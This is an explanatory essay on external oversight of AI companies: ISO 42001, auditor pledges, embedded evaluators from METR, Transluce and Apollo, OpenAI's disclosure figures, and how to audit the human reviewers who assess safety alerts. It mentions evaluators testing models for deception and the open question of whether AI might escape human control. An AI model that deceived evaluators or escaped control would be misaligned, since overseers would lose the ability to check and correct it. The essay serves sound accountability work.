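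ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Under it, a company sets objectives for its AI systems, assesses the risks, assigns responsibilities and checks its own performance. A certification body examines whether the company does this, usually with a full audit every three years and smaller ones in between. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for human reviewers, so a certificate is better evidence that someone is responsible for a review process than that the process works. A company could probably obtain one while its reviewers missed nearly half of the true alerts, as long as it had a process for measuring and managing the problem.

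### New outside checks on AI developers

On 3 December 2026, Trump administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for an AI safety agreement the companies had signed in September. Each company agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

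Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was getting "employee-like access". Anthropic said evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR has six people on site and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

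METR's first reports under these terms show how much the right to redact matters. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms.

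Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, though it is somewhat reassuring that METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

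OpenAI announced a similar programme on 16 November, with staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI must approve these staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but OpenAI's board-level safety committee will get the complete findings. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused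 and how that affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project involving six people over four months. Apollo can also publicly explain the limits on its work. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that the assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal chat. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

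The restriction on conversations would be a serious problem in an audit of human review. The log might show six minutes per alert, while any reviewer could tell the auditor in an informal conversation that nobody reads past the highlighted sentence. An auditor needs to be able to hear this without the reviewer's employer finding out who said it.

Most of this work is about how AI models behave, and little of it seems likely to cover the staff who decide whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police, even though their decisions would be easier to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI developers is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might escape human control and companies rarely make claims that anyone can clearly verify. This is a strong objection to treating the new assessments like financial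 audits, but it applies much less to alert review. A company could state that its reviewers catch 80% of the threats planted to test them, and an auditor could check that claim within weeks.

### What outsiders can learn from OpenAI's figures

People without any special access have to rely on what a company publishes. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives these figures for January to June 2026:

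| What OpenAI counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Government requests for user data other than content | 620 |
| Government requests for content | 146 |
| Emergency requests from governments | 28 |
| Reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | 126,597 |

The first three rows count cases in which an authority approached OpenAI. In a referral, OpenAI approaches the authority, so these rows don't measure how often reviewers decide to call the police. The last row counts reports that OpenAI made, about 700 a day, but only about child safety. It doesn't show how many of those reports were correct, how many a person had checked or how many cases OpenAI missed.

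The page's main figures don't include referrals to the police over violence, although OpenAI has disclosed elsewhere that it made more than 200 in the third quarter. To judge the reviewers, an outsider would also need to know how many alerts they read, how many they escalated, how long the alerts waited and how the reviewers did on seeded tests.

OpenAI could publish these totals without revealing any user's conversation. It might reasonably keep its exact thresholds and the wording of test cases secret, since someone planning an attack could use them to avoid detection. An outside auditor could check those details and confirm the published totals.

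### Notes written for the auditor

Reviewers who know that auditors will read their notes may put more effort into writing defensible notes than into making good decisions. A reviewer can dismiss an alert after a glance, quote the highlighted message and add "no stated intent". The note cites evidence and a criterion, so an auditor with a checklist would probably accept it. Writing notes also takes time away from reading. A reviewer who has six minutes per alert and spends two on the note has only four left to read.

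Companies have made a similar complaint about financial audits. In 2015 the US Chamber of Commerce told regulators that PCAOB inspections were leading auditors to demand excessive documentation of management reviews. Managers who must write down all their reasoning while checking the accounts may well check them less carefully.

Auditors should rely mainly on tests of outcomes. A polished note doesn't help a reviewer who dismissed a simulated attacker planted by the auditor, and it doesn't help much in a blind re-review if the second reviewers can't see it. Organisations can manipulate outcome tests too, but this takes more effort than writing a polished note, because they would have to learn the test cases in advance or influence which alerts the auditor samples.

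Outcome tests can also distort reviewers' decisions. If the auditor counts only missed attackers, a reviewer can get a perfect score by escalating everything. The auditor could detect this by adding harmless test cases. If 100 of these involved crime novelists, a normal reviewer at the invented service would wrongly escalate about five, while one who escalates out of fear might escalate 50.

Judging reviewers by real outcomes can be unfair because hindsight makes warning signs look obvious. Someone who knows that a user later killed people will probably read an ambiguous message from months earlier as a threat. An auditor can reduce this bias by mixing the case with similar ones that didn't end in violence and having people who don't know the outcomes review them all. If most of these people also dismiss the alert, the fault may lie more with the criteria or the available evidence than with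 the original reviewer.

Notes are still useful for finding out why a reviewer got a case wrong, and an auditor can test whether they mislead people. One group would judge a set of closed cases from the conversations alone, and another would also see the original reviewer's notes. If the second group accepts verdicts that an expert panel considers wrong much more often than the first group does, the notes are misleading them.
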